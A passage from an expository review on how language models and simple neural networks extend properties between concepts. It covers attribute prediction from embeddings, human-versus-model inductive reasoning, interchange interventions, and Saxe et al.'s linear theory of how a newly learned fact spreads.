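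Regression uses the target's own vector. For each attribute, the researcher looks for one weight per vector entry, so that the weighted sum of the entries comes close to the known values. Because "is green" gets its own weights, the method can learn that a certain direction goes with green things of any category. With vectors of several hundred numbers and only 541 concepts, the weights can overfit, matching the known concepts very well but failing on new ones. Partial least squares, a common form of regression for this task, reduces overfitting by compressing the vectors and the attribute lists into a few shared dimensions. In *Prediction is not Explanation*, Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) found that 25 dimensions worked best for the McRae norms. Earlier studies had often used 50 to 300, which caused overfitting.

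Label spreading starts with a graph that includes thousands of words without known attributes and connects each word to its nearest neighbors. The known concepts pass their values to their neighbors, which pass them on in turn until the values settle. An unfamiliar tool can then receive attributes even if none of its neighbors has known attributes, as long as those neighbors resemble tools that do. Rosenfeld and Erk used a version that keeps known concepts close to their measured values and can pull a new word's values toward zero instead of taking them from its neighbors.

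Projection onto an axis does not need any known concepts. To order animals by size, a researcher subtracts the vector for "small" from the vector for "large" and calculates how far each animal's vector v extends along the difference a:

score = (v · a) / |a|.

Suppose, with invented vectors, that a is (3, 4), robin is (2, 1), hawk is (3, 1) and ostrich is (2, 3). The scores are 2 for robin, 2.6 for hawk and 3.6 for ostrich, which correctly ranks the birds by size. A rule that averaged the sizes of the ostrich's neighbors would probably underestimate its size, because most birds are small.

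The scores only give an order, so the researcher would need some known weights to convert them into kilograms. The words in any one pair also differ in ways unrelated to size, so it is safer to average several pairs like "huge" and "tiny". The method suits attributes that come in degrees and have words for both extremes, such as size, speed or danger, but it is hard to see what axis would work for "has seeds".

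### How accurate the predictions are

Rosenfeld and Erk compared the first three kinds of method using vectors based on word counts, an approach that predates modern language models. They divided the words into ten groups and predicted the attributes of each group from the other nine. They scored the predictions for each word by average precision, which is higher when the right attributes are ranked near the top. If a word has two attributes and the method ranks them first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at the first attribute and 2/4 at the second, so the score is their average, 0.75.

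The methods were tested on four datasets, including the McRae norms and one whose attributes are the WordNet categories above each word. The table gives average scores for these two. The baseline ranks attributes by how many known words have them. The support vector machine is another kind of regression.

| Method | McRae norms | WordNet categories |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency baseline | 0.108 | 0.303 |
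| Similarity-weighted sum | 0.327 | 0.457 |
| Partial least squares | 0.317 | 0.442 |
| Support vector machine | 0.317 | 0.514 |
| Label spreading | 0.361 | 0.470 |

Label spreading did best on the McRae norms, and the support vector machine did best on the WordNet categories. Rosenfeld and Erk suggest this is because an empty cell in WordNet means that the word does not belong to the category, while in the McRae norms it may only mean that nobody mentioned the attribute. For example, "has a tail" is listed for squirrel and zebra but not for tiger. Regression treats such a gap as evidence against tails, while label spreading can fill it in from the word's neighbors.

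All the methods easily beat the frequency baseline, but that baseline is weak. Rosenfeld and Erk did not include a baseline that gives each concept the most common attributes of its category, so we can't tell from their scores whether similarity contributes anything beyond identifying the category, such as recognizing that a lime is a fruit.

Herasimchyk and colleagues repeated the task with the input embeddings of BERT, a 2018 language model. They took the ten highest-ranked attributes for each concept and got an F1 score of 0.25 on the McRae norms. For a concept with 13 listed attributes, this means about three of the ten were right.

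They then measured the highest score the method could reach if the vectors contained all the information, by predicting the McRae lists from themselves. This raised F1 only to 0.27, because partial least squares has to compress 2,526 attributes into 25 dimensions and most of the attributes are too rare to be preserved. A score of 0.25 is therefore not evidence that BERT's embeddings lack the information.

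An F1 score above zero is not good evidence that a model's representations contain the attributes being predicted. When Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced each concept's attributes with the same number of random ones, F1 was still 0.10. When they replaced only the categories, so that a raven might become a fruit, a musical instrument and a building, F1 fell only to 0.23. They find this small drop surprising, but the concepts kept their other attributes, so a method could still predict a raven's wings from its similarity to other birds. A separate score for the false categories would show whether the method had learned those too.

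One control used norms by Binder and colleagues, in which people rated 535 words on scales such as taste and brightness. Predictions from BERT's embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.74 with these ratings. Herasimchyk and colleagues then replaced every rating with the difference in length between the word and the name of the scale. The correlation was still above 0.7, not significantly lower than before. They attribute this mainly to the many ties among the length differences. Another possible reason is that the length differences put the scales in a similar order for many words. The names "taste", "bright" and "temperature" have 5, 6 and 11 letters, so the differences are 2, 3 and 8 for "cat" and 0, 1 and 6 for "horse". A method could do well by predicting the same order for every word. Comparing it with a baseline that always predicts each scale's average over the known concepts would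 reveal this.

Another measure separated real ratings from nonsense much better. Herasimchyk and colleagues counted how many of a concept's ten nearest neighbors in the real table were also among its ten nearest in the predicted one. The overlap was 56% for the Binder ratings, 30% for the differences in word length and 19% for shuffled ratings. They conclude that the embeddings capture which concepts are alike, but that this does not show the embeddings contain individual attributes.

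Relying only on similarity matters less for prediction than for explanation. A correct prediction that robins have wings is useful even if it comes only from the robin's similarity to other birds. But such predictions are likely to fail where a concept differs from its neighbors.

These results may not apply to the middle layers of a current language model. Unlike BERT's input embeddings, activations in those layers reflect the context and may contain more information about individual attributes. The low ceiling would probably remain, because it comes from the norms and the method.

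### Why limes come out red

For "lime", Rosenfeld and Erk's label spreading method correctly ranked "a fruit" first and "is edible" second. It got the color wrong, ranking "is yellow" seventh and "is red" tenth, with "is green" outside the top ten.

The method got both results in the same way. Writers use "lime" much as they use the names of other fruits, so the method gives limes the attributes of those fruits. For example, if lemon contributed 0.4 of the prediction, orange 0.3 and strawberry 0.3 (these weights are invented), "a fruit" would get a value of 1, "is yellow" 0.4 and "is red" 0.3. "Is green" would get zero because none of these fruits has that attribute. Rosenfeld and Erk point out that regression could avoid this mistake, because it might find a component for green in the vector for "lime" itself.

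The method is less accurate for concepts without a clear category. It predicted that a dandelion is both a fruit and a vegetable, and that it tastes sweet. Its average precision was 0.048 for dandelion, compared with 0.407 for lime.

The color of limes is hard to predict because the concepts most similar to limes are not green. A common explanation for such results is that attributes shared by a whole category are easy to predict and distinctive ones are hard, but that doesn't explain this case, since many things are green.

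Rosenfeld and Erk tested two possible explanations. They grouped words by attribute and calculated how well label spreading had predicted the full attribute lists of the words in each group. One group, for example, contained all the words with "made of metal". They measured the distinctiveness of an attribute as 1 divided by the number of words that have it, and the consistency of a group as how much its words' attribute lists overlap. Birds have high consistency because most have wings, beaks and feathers, while things "used by humans" have low consistency because they include both trombones and submarines.

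On the McRae norms, accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with consistency but only −0.15 with distinctiveness. The pattern was similar on the other datasets, where the correlations with consistency were between 0.43 and 0.73. The accuracy score covers each word's complete list of attributes, so these results show that the attributes of birds are easy to predict overall, but not that "has wings" in particular is. They still suggest that the number of concepts with an attribute matters less than how similar those concepts are to one another.

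However, Rosenfeld and Erk left out groups with fewer than five words, which excludes the most distinctive attributes. According to Herasimchyk and colleagues, 67% of the McRae attributes belong to only one concept. No method that learns an attribute from known examples can predict these, because hiding the one concept that has the attribute leaves no examples. These attributes account for about 1,690 of the 7,259 listed pairs, so even a perfect method of this kind would miss 23% of the pairs.

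The common explanation is therefore right about attributes that belong to a single concept. Whether it is right about other attributes depends on whether they follow the similarity structure. Taxonomic attributes such as "an animal" usually do. Perceptual attributes vary. "Has wings" mostly follows categories, while "is red" applies to some fruits, birds and vehicles. Text may also contain too little information about how things look. In *Using Sparse Semantic Embeddings Learned from Multimodal Text and Image Data* (2018), vectors learned from text and images together predicted people's lists better than vectors learned from either alone.

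Taxonomy is also much less useful for verbs. In Rosenfeld and Erk's tests, the best method for WordNet categories scored 0.64 on nouns but 0.20 on verbs. For a dataset of social and emotional categories, the scores were 0.60 on nouns and 0.59 on verbs. These two scores may be close because such categories include different parts of speech. "Church", "pray" and "spiritual" are all religious, although they have little else in common.

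### What people list and what a model affirms

Norms are a poor substitute for a model's own answers. A current language model would almost certainly say that tigers have tails, but a method that correctly predicts this would be marked wrong under the McRae norms. In other norms that Rosenfeld and Erk used, an attribute counts if a single participant mentioned it, so "walk" is a correct attribute of "ride" but "metal" is an incorrect one for "pedal".

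The norms also measure something different from a model's probabilities. In the norms, 14 of 30 people listed "is dangerous" for knives, but the other 16 didn't necessarily think knives are safe. A model's probability for "knives are dangerous" could be close to 1, in which case a method that predicted 0.47 from the norms would be far off.

To predict what the model affirms, a researcher should therefore replace the norms with the model's answers, for both the known concepts and the target. The researcher could get these answers by prompting the model or, as Misra proposes, by training it further to classify statements such as "cats have fur" and "dogs can fly" as true or false. However, the extra training changes the model's weights, so it may also change some of the answers.

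Two datasets come closer to what is needed because they record when an attribute does not apply. Rosenfeld and Erk describe one, used by Herbelot and Vecchi, that gives 72 animals a value for each of 54 attributes. *Modelling General Properties of Nouns by Selectively Averaging Contextualised Embeddings* (2020) uses an extension of the McRae norms with true positive and negative examples for every attribute, and keeps only the 50 attributes with at least ten positive examples. A researcher could ask a model the questions in either dataset and see where its answers differ from people's.

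Using the model's answers may also change which method works best. When the model answers no to a question, the empty cell is a real negative, as in WordNet, where the support vector machine beat label spreading. Regression is therefore worth trying first, especially for colors and other attributes shared across categories. For attributes that only one concept has, the researcher still has to ask the model directly.

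## Predicting how a model extends a fact stated in its prompt

A researcher can state a new fact about one concept in a prompt and ask whether it applies to another. For example, the researcher might ask, "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" and then instruct the model to answer yes or no. "Daxable" is an invented word, so the model has to answer from what it has learned about dogs and corgis. The researcher then asks the same question about other concepts and compares the answers with each concept's similarity to dogs.

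A bare yes or no would hide how close the decision was. If the model's output probabilities are available, the researcher can calculate

P = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)).

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and "No" a probability of 0.1, P is 0.75. This is the value to predict.

### What an invented property can test

Only the property in these prompts is invented, and the concepts already appear in the model's training text. Sobotka and colleagues point out that studies of already trained models and real entities cannot control which properties appear with which entities in that text. Such a study can show that a model treats corgis like other dogs, but not what in the training text caused this.

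An invented word like "daxable" also doesn't indicate what kind of property it names, so it cannot show whether a model uses one kind of similarity for anatomy and another for behavior. Partly invented properties would help. In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) used "has the T9 hormone", which is unfamiliar but clearly biological. They averaged their results over such properties and fully invented ones, but a researcher could analyze the two kinds separately.

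How likely a model is to extend a fact also depends on the fact's wording. Padmanabhan and colleagues told models that "all bears", "bears", or "some bears" had a new property, and asked about one particular bear. Both models they tested, the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL, were most likely to extend the property after "all bears", less likely after "bears", and least likely after "some bears". Adults and children aged four and over show the same order. When the fact used the plain plural, as in "bears", the models were also less likely to extend properties of objects than properties of animals. A researcher comparing concepts should therefore use the same wording for each.

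A model can also answer "no" for reasons unrelated to the concepts. Padmanabhan and colleagues kept only these two of their ten initial models, partly because many of the others tended to answer "no" when asked whether all the objects in a set had some color, even when they all did. A model with that bias would seem unlikely to extend any property.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The broadest comparison between models and people is *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in early 2023. Han, Ransom and colleagues wrote 792 pairs of arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles, using the placeholder "property P" instead of an invented word. They asked both models and 110 people which argument in each pair was stronger.

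The pairs covered eleven findings from Osherson and colleagues, most of which appear in the discussion of human induction above. The two new ones are specificity and the inclusion fallacy. Specificity is people's tendency to find a conclusion about all birds more convincing than one about all animals. The inclusion fallacy is their tendency to find the inference from robins to all birds stronger than the one from robins to ostriches, even though ostriches are birds.

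The table shows the number of domains, out of three, in which each group significantly preferred the argument that the finding predicts. "General" conclusions are about a whole category, such as all birds, and "specific" ones are about a single kind, such as sparrows.

| Finding | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Typicality | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Specificity | 3 | 0 | 3 |
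| Monotonicity, general | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Monotonicity, specific | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Diversity, general | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Diversity, specific | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exceptions to monotonicity, general | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Exceptions to monotonicity, specific | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Asymmetry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inclusion fallacy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 reproduced the effects of similarity, typicality and specificity throughout, while GPT-3.5 reproduced almost none of them. However, GPT-3.5's answers depended heavily on which argument came first, and Han and colleagues found all three effects in GPT-3.5 in an earlier evaluation that used both orders. Researchers should therefore ask each question in both orders and average the answers.

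A zero in the table is weaker evidence that an effect is absent in a model than in people. Each model gave only 24 answers per finding and domain, so it had to prefer the predicted argument at least 18 times for the result to be significant. People gave about 220 ratings but still showed no preference for diverse evidence. Han and colleagues could not fully explain this, but they suggest that the wide range of animals and vehicles in the experiment may have made the differences within each pair seem small.

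GPT-4 differed most clearly from people on exceptions to monotonicity. People tend to find the inference from flies to bees weaker when orangutans also have the property. GPT-4 significantly preferred the argument with the extra animal or object in all three domains, and in its written reasoning it often treated additional examples as additional support. Han and colleagues suggest people assume that someone chose the examples to be helpful. A helpful person who wanted to show that bees have the property would not mention orangutans, and GPT-4 may not have considered how the examples were chosen. The similarity-coverage model correctly predicts people's judgments in such cases, so it would have predicted the opposite of GPT-4's answers.

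In a second experiment, people and models rated 1,168 single arguments from 0 to 100. For specific conclusions, GPT-4's ratings matched people's almost as well as the similarity-coverage model did when it used human similarity ratings. For inferences from one mammal to all mammals, GPT-4's ratings did not correlate with people's. Han and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made GPT-4 less likely to go beyond established facts.

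They also asked the models to rate the similarity of each pair of concepts, and put those ratings into the similarity-coverage model. With GPT-3.5's ratings, the formula matched people's answers better than GPT-3.5's own answers did on four of the six sets of specific arguments, and worse on none. So GPT-3.5 could rate similarity sensibly without using those similarities well in its inferences. A rule that uses a model's similarities may therefore predict people's answers better than the model's own. These comparisons measured only agreement with people's answers, so they do not show how well a model's similarities predict its own answers.

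No published study seems to have replicated all of the findings on models from 2025 or 2026. The experiment by Padmanabhan and colleagues is the closest test on newer models, but it varied the wording of the fact rather than the similarity of the concepts. The results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are therefore mostly of historical interest.

### Category membership against similarity

In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra set out to explain the models' own answers. They told a model that a category, such as birds, had a property, and asked whether a narrower concept, such as robins, also had it. People are more willing to extend a property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, even though they agree that both are birds. If models relied only on category membership, they would extend the property equally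 to robins and penguins.

The data contain 1,281 concepts in 44 categories, from food, with 291 members, to jewelry, with 15. Rodriguez and colleagues paired each category with all its members and an equal number of non-members, half of them the concepts most similar to the category and half the least similar. This gave 4,032 pairs for each of two similarity measures: SPoSE, which is based on people's odd-one-out choices, and the cosine between word-sense vectors.

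The experiment used four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions. Taxonomic sensitivity is the share of pairs for which P was above 0.5 for a member or below 0.5 for an outsider, which is the accuracy of predicting "yes" for members and "no" for everything else. The rank correlation compares P with similarity.

| Model | Taxonomic sensitivity, word senses | Taxonomic sensitivity, SPoSE | Rank correlation, word senses | Rank correlation, SPoSE |
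|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.65 |

Membership alone therefore predicts 79% to 90% of the answers, compared with 50% for guessing. Replacing "are daxable" with "have feps" in half of the prompts changed these figures by at most one percentage point. When the properties did not match, for example when birds were daxable and the question was whether robins have feps, the models answered "no" in 83% to 98% of cases, so they were not just answering "yes" to any question about related concepts.

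To separate membership from similarity, Rodriguez and colleagues divided the pairs into four groups: similar members, dissimilar members, similar outsiders and dissimilar outsiders. Within each category, "similar" means above the median similarity for its pairs. These are Gemma 2 9B's answers for one example from each group, after the prompt stated that garden tools are daxable:

| Concept | Garden tool? | SPoSE similarity | P |
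|---|---|---|---|
| shovel | yes | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| hose | yes | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| spear | no | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| ham | no | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The model was more willing to extend the property to a hose than to a spear, even though a spear is more similar to garden tools. Similarity still mattered within each group. The shovel scored higher than the hose among garden tools, and the spear scored far higher than the ham among the other objects. Similarity raised the spear's score to just over 0.5, so a rule based only on whether an object is a garden tool gets the spear wrong.

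The averages show a similar pattern. Members mostly averaged above 0.5, whether or not they were similar to the category. Non-members rarely did, even when they were similar to it, although similar non-members did in Llama 3 with SPoSE. So membership usually determines the model's answer and similarity affects how strongly the model gives it, though similarity can reverse the answer when the two conflict.

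The correlations overstate the role of similarity. Half of the outsiders are as unlike the category as possible, so similarity would correlate with the answers even if it had no effect on them. Suppose a model gives one value of P to all members and a lower one to all outsiders, and members are no more similar to the category than the closest outsiders are. The rank correlation within a category would still be about 0.43, which is higher than any of the correlations for word senses. Comparing members only with members, and outsiders only with outsiders, gives better evidence for an effect of similarity.

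SPoSE has no vectors for categories, so Rodriguez and colleagues averaged the vectors of each category's members. The vector for "bird" therefore contains information about which concepts are birds. This gives SPoSE a further advantage and may partly explain why it correlates more strongly with the answers. Leaving each member out of the average when calculating its similarity to the category would remove some of this advantage.

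Membership probably matters less for other kinds of question. If all birds are daxable and robins are birds, then robins must be daxable, so a model has a good reason to rely on membership here. A fact about robins doesn't have to be true of sparrows. The plain plural "birds are daxable" also allows exceptions, as "birds fly" does, so a lower probability for penguins isn't necessarily a mistake. Repeating the test with "all birds" would show how much of the similarity effect depends on allowing exceptions.

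Rodriguez and colleagues also reversed the question, asking, for instance, whether birds are daxable given that robins are. This changed the answer from "yes" to "no" for only 24% to 49% of member pairs, depending on the model. The models therefore often extended the property in both directions, although only extending it from a category to its members is logically safe. A different prompt format raised the figure for Gemma 2 2B from 24% to 55%.

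### Testing the cause inside the model

A model's answers can't show whether it computes membership and similarity separately. To study this, Rodriguez and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method for finding a part of a model's activations that plays a particular role. They began with the hypothesis that the model represents whether the second concept is a kind of the first and uses this to answer.

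The test is an interchange intervention, which moves part of an activation from one run of the model to another:

1. Run the model on a prompt about birds and orchids, called the base. The answer should be "no".
2. Run it on a prompt about birds and robins, called the source. The answer should be "yes".
3. Choose a layer and a token, and copy part of the source's activation there into the base run.
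4. Let the base run continue. If the copied part represents "is a kind of", the answer should change to "yes", even though the prompt is still about orchids.

Copying the whole activation would also move unrelated information about robins, so the method has to find the right part. In the simplest case, this part is a single direction u with length 1. The new activation is

h′ = h_b + (u · h_s − u · h_b) u,

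where h_b is the activation from the base run and h_s is the one from the source run. Take u = (0.6, 0.8), h_b = (2, 1) and h_s = (1, 8). The base has a value of 2 along u and the source has a value of 7, so the intervention adds 5u and gives (5, 5). The new activation has the source's value along u and keeps the base's value in the perpendicular direction.

In general, the method learns a rotation of the activation and swaps several of the rotated coordinates. Training adjusts only the rotation, not the model's weights, until the swaps produce the answers the hypothesis predicts. Rodriguez and colleagues then measured interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted answer, on new pairs of prompts. Swaps that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because the base and the source should have the same answer in about half of the pairs.

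They trained the rotation on 3,000 prompts, balanced between members and outsiders. The swaps worked well at the last token of the second concept's name, at around layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B. Swaps at the first concept's name worked poorly, as one would expect, because the model has not yet read the second concept.

A learned rotation might be flexible enough to produce almost any output, so as a control, Rodriguez and colleagues trained rotations to make the model favor the irrelevant words "chart" and "view" instead of "yes" and "no". Accuracy was always lower than in the real task, which suggests that the original rotations captured something the model uses to answer these questions.

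They then looked for the influence of similarity in two ways:

- **Ambiguous training.** They trained rotations only on similar members and dissimilar outsiders, such as shovel and ham for garden tools. Membership and similarity predict the same answers for these pairs, so the rotation could rely on either. They then tested it on dissimilar members and similar outsiders, such as hose and spear, where the two predict different answers. Accuracy fell substantially in every model, so the rotations had relied at least partly on similarity.
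- **Unambiguous training.** They took the rotations trained on the balanced mix, in which similarity alone often gives the wrong answer, and tested them on the same kind of conflicting pairs. With SPoSE, the best accuracy fell from 0.80–0.85 to 0.63–0.67. With word senses, it fell only from 0.86–0.90 to 0.81–0.85.

### How far the two are entangled

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that membership and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in the models. Their results support a weaker claim, that the part of the activation their method found carries information about both.

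Accuracy fell by 17 to 18 points when similarity was measured with SPoSE, but by only 3 to 5 when it was measured with word senses. The conflicting pairs were selected separately for each measure, so the drop may be larger with SPoSE because its pairs were harder.

The accuracy score also compares each swapped answer with the correct taxonomy, not with the model's own answer. Gemma 2 9B leaned slightly toward "yes" for spears. If a swap copies that judgment into another prompt, the answer there may become "yes", which the score counts as an error. Some of the fall in accuracy may therefore reflect the models' tendency, already seen in their answers, to make more mistakes when similarity and membership conflict. Comparing the swapped answers with the model's own answers to the source prompts would separate these explanations.

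Finally, similarity still helped to predict membership in the balanced training mix, because members were more similar to their category than the dissimilar half of the outsiders were. A rotation could therefore score better by using similarity as well as membership. Training only on conflicting pairs would be a stricter test. If a rotation trained on them worked equally well for all pairs, the model would have a usable representation of membership that was largely separate from similarity.

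For prediction, it doesn't matter much whether membership and similarity can be separated. A researcher can start with membership, add similarity, and let the effect of similarity differ between members and non-members.

### Similarity from inside the model

The four models were small by current standards. The concepts were all concrete objects, so the results may not apply to abstract concepts such as love, or to improvised categories such as things to pack for a camping trip. The balance between membership and similarity may also differ for properties whose kind is clear, such as diseases. Sobotka and colleagues found that a prompt that implies a different grouping can override the one a model learned in training.

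Neither similarity measure came from the models tested, which is the biggest limitation for predicting a model's answers. Rodriguez and colleagues chose the outsiders by similarity, so using each model's own vectors would have given each model different questions. They kept the questions the same so they could compare models, but a researcher who only wants to predict one model could use that model's own vectors.

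In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) prompted five models with lists of four members of a category, such as four sports, and measured how each list changed the probability of each possible next word. They predicted these changes from the similarity between each word's embedding in the model and the average embedding of the four examples. They also tried weighting some directions in the embedding space more than others before measuring similarity, using weights learned from other categories.

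The reweighted similarity predicted the probabilities for held-out categories better in three of the five models, equally well in one, and worse in one. When Lepori and colleagues predicted the models' activations instead, using the same weights for every list worked at least as well as a more flexible method that could adapt to each list. One reweighted table may therefore serve many categories. But continuing a list of sports is a different task from extending an invented property, and the same weights may not suit both.

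A direct test would take little computation. With 24 birds, there are 552 ways to state a property of one bird and ask about another. The researcher would ask each question with and without the stated fact, and calculate the similarities between birds from the model's activations for their names. Because every concept is a bird, that category could not explain differences between the answers, although finer groupings such as songbirds could. Adding mammals and vehicles would show whether similarities calculated the same way predict the model's answers across categories.

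## Predicting how far a fact learned in training will spread

Training a model on a new fact changes weights that the model uses for many concepts, so it can affect concepts that the new text never mentions. For example, training a model on the statement that robins have sesamoid bones may also change what it predicts about sparrows and whales.

### The prediction for a simple network

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) solves this problem exactly for a linear network with one hidden layer. The input identifies an item, such as a robin. The hidden layer represents the item as a vector h, and each output gives the strength of one property, which is the dot product of h with that property's weights w.

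To teach the network that robins have a new property, they add an output for the property, set its weights to zero, and train only these weights until the output for robins is 1. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If hᵢ is the vector for robin, each step is

Δw = λ(1 − w · hᵢ) hᵢ,

where λ sets the size of the steps. Every step is a multiple of hᵢ, so w always points along hᵢ. The steps stop when w · hᵢ = 1, which gives w = hᵢ/|hᵢ|². For any other item j, the output is then

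ŷⱼ = hⱼ · hᵢ / |hᵢ|².

In an invented example, the vectors are (2, 1) for robin, (2, 0.5) for sparrow and (−1, 1) for whale. The output for each animal is the dot product of its vector with robin's, divided by the squared length of robin's vector, which is 5. This gives 5/5 = 1 for robin, (4 + 0.5)/5 = 0.9 for sparrow and (−2 + 1)/5 = −0.2 for whale. The network therefore extends the property almost fully to sparrows and slightly lowers its output for whales.

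This is also the Gaussian-process prediction from a single known concept, with raw dot products as the similarities and no noise. It equals the cosine between the two vectors multiplied by |hⱼ|/|hᵢ|, so cosines alone leave out the effect of the vectors' lengths. If the network learns the property for sparrows instead, the output for robins is 4.5/4.25 = 1.06.

The length of training doesn't affect the ranking. If training stops when the output for robins has only reached 0.5, the outputs for sparrows and whales are 0.45 and −0.1, in the same proportions as before.

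The stage at which the network learns the fact does matter, because the hidden vectors themselves develop over time. Saxe and colleagues show that the network learns broad distinctions before fine ones. It takes a time of about

(τ/s) ln(s/ε)

to learn a distinction, where s is how strongly the distinction shows in the data, ε is the small value it starts from, and τ is the unit of time. A distinction that is twice as strong therefore takes roughly half as long. Suppose that the network has learned to separate animals from plants but not birds from fish, so canary and salmon are both (1, 1) and oak is (1, −1). A new property of canaries then extends fully to salmon and not at all to oaks. Once the network also separates birds from fish, the vectors might be (1, 1, 1) for canary, (1, 1, −1) for salmon and (1, −1, 0) for oak, and the prediction for salmon drops to 0.33. Saxe and colleagues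 compare this with children, who at first extend a new property such as being warm-blooded to distantly related things and later only to closer ones.

The same formula, with vectors for properties in place of vectors for items, gives the other properties a network will infer when it learns that a new item has a familiar property. For example, if the network learns that a "blick" can move, and its vector for "has legs" is similar to its vector for "can move", it will also predict that blicks have legs.

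### What the formula assumes

The formula holds only if training changes only the new property's weights, those weights start at zero, and the network trains on that fact alone until the output reaches 1. It also requires linear outputs and plain gradient descent.

Training a language model breaks most of these conditions. All the weights can change, including those that produce the hidden vectors, so the similarities may shift while the model learns the fact. The words that describe the new property usually already have output vectors. The model turns its scores into probabilities, so making one word more likely makes others less likely.

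Most developers also use an optimizer such as Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. In the example, Adam would change both new weights at the same rate, because it removes the difference in size between the two entries of robin's vector. The weights would end at (⅓, ⅓), and the outputs would be 0.83 for sparrows and 0 for whales instead of 0.9 and −0.2. Sparrows still rank above whales, but in a real model we can expect the formula to predict little more than this order.

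Rescaling a network's hidden vectors can change their cosines without changing the network's answers, but it also changes how the network spreads a new fact. Multiplying the second entry of each vector by 3 makes robin (2, 3), sparrow (2, 1.5) and whale (−1, 3). A new property of robins then extends to sparrows with a value of 0.65 and to whales with 0.54. Saxe and colleagues found that networks trained from small random weights end up with nearly the same similarities as one another, while networks trained from large ones may not.

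This kind of prediction should therefore use the model's own dot products without rescaling them, because gradient descent uses the same scaling. Any offset that all the vectors share should be kept for the same reason. If 10 were added to the first entry of each of the three original vectors, the output for whales would be 0.75, and centering the vectors would hide this effect.

### Spreading a fact between things with nothing in common

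According to the formula, a fact doesn't spread between items with perpendicular vectors. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2021) disputes the general idea that networks can only generalize between things that share attributes. Mitchell and Bowers trained two small networks to copy five-digit binary numbers. The training set contained the 16 even numbers, which end in 0, and the test set contained the 16 odd ones, so neither network received a 1 in the last position during training.

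An ordinary network copied an average of 12% of the odd numbers correctly over 100 runs, because training never changed the weights attached to that input. A convolutional network, which uses the same weights at every position, copied all of them. Mitchell and Bowers also report that shared weights let a network distinguish patterns such as "ga ti ga" and "ga ti ti" when all the test syllables are new.

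This is a good objection to predicting from the similarity of inputs, but comparing gradients avoids it. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how much the output for fact x would change if each weight increased slightly. Training on x moves the weights along this gradient. For a small step of size η, the output for another fact y therefore changes by about

Δf(y) ≈ η ∇f(x) · ∇f(y).

If only a new property's weights can change, the gradient for an item is its hidden vector, and the expression reduces to the dot product that Saxe and colleagues derived. If the positions share weights, copying a 1 in the second position depends on the same weight as copying a 1 in the last, so the gradients overlap even though the inputs do not.

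Language models also apply the same weights at every token, so a model can use what it has learned about robins wherever the word appears. But whether it extends a fact about robins to sparrows still depends on how similarly it processes the two words.

### Why related words have similar vectors

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart propose a reason for the similarities that the formula takes as given. Words that are close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text more often than their separate frequencies would suggest. Word2vec learns vectors whose dot products approximate

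Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ)),

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the probabilities of the two words. If Mᵢⱼ depends only on the number of steps d between two words in the taxonomy, the dot products must also follow the taxonomy.

For a small taxonomy of organisms, Nava and Wyart fit the curve 1.967e^(−1.235d), where d is the number of steps between two concepts. The curve falls by a factor of about 3.4 with each step. If we put it into the formula of Saxe and colleagues, a new property of birds would extend to fish, two steps away through "animal", with a value of 0.085, and to trees, four steps away through "organism", with a value of 0.007. Both values are small, but the one for fish is twelve times the one for trees. The curve describes averages, so individual pairs of words will depart from it.

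Nava and Wyart tested the theory on thousands of small trees drawn from WordNet. In both word2vec and the output vectors of Gemma 2B, the main directions of variation matched the theory's predictions much better than they did when the words were shuffled. The theory also reproduces Park et al.'s finding that the difference between a category's vector and its parent's is nearly perpendicular to the parent's. Word counts alone can therefore produce such right angles, so they are not evidence that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

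A developer who has the training text but hasn't yet trained the model could use word counts to make a first estimate of which concepts will end up similar. However, the mathematics applies directly only to models like word2vec, and Nava and Wyart left out ambiguous words, which a language model represents differently in different contexts.

### Teaching BERT that robins can dax

Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models*, taught new facts to the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT by changing the models' weights. These models have between 206 and 355 million parameters and are several generations old. They predict missing words and do not directly judge whether a statement is true, so the work had two stages.

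In the first stage, Misra and colleagues trained the models to classify statements about 521 concepts as true or false. The statements came from property norms, which are lists of the properties that participants gave for each concept. The researchers first filled gaps in these lists. For example, participants had listed "has a mouth" for only 6 of 152 animals. For each true statement, the researchers added a false one that gave the same property to a similar concept, such as a horse instead of a zebra. They then tested the models on properties that had not appeared in this training. The models' F1 scores were 0.78 or 0.79, compared with 0.66 by chance.

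In the second stage, they trained a model on a new fact, such as "a robin can dax", until it classified the fact as true. They then measured the average log-probability the model gave to "true" for the same statement about other animals, reset the weights, and repeated this with another fact. They did this 2,400 times per model, teaching each new property for one to five animals from the same category.

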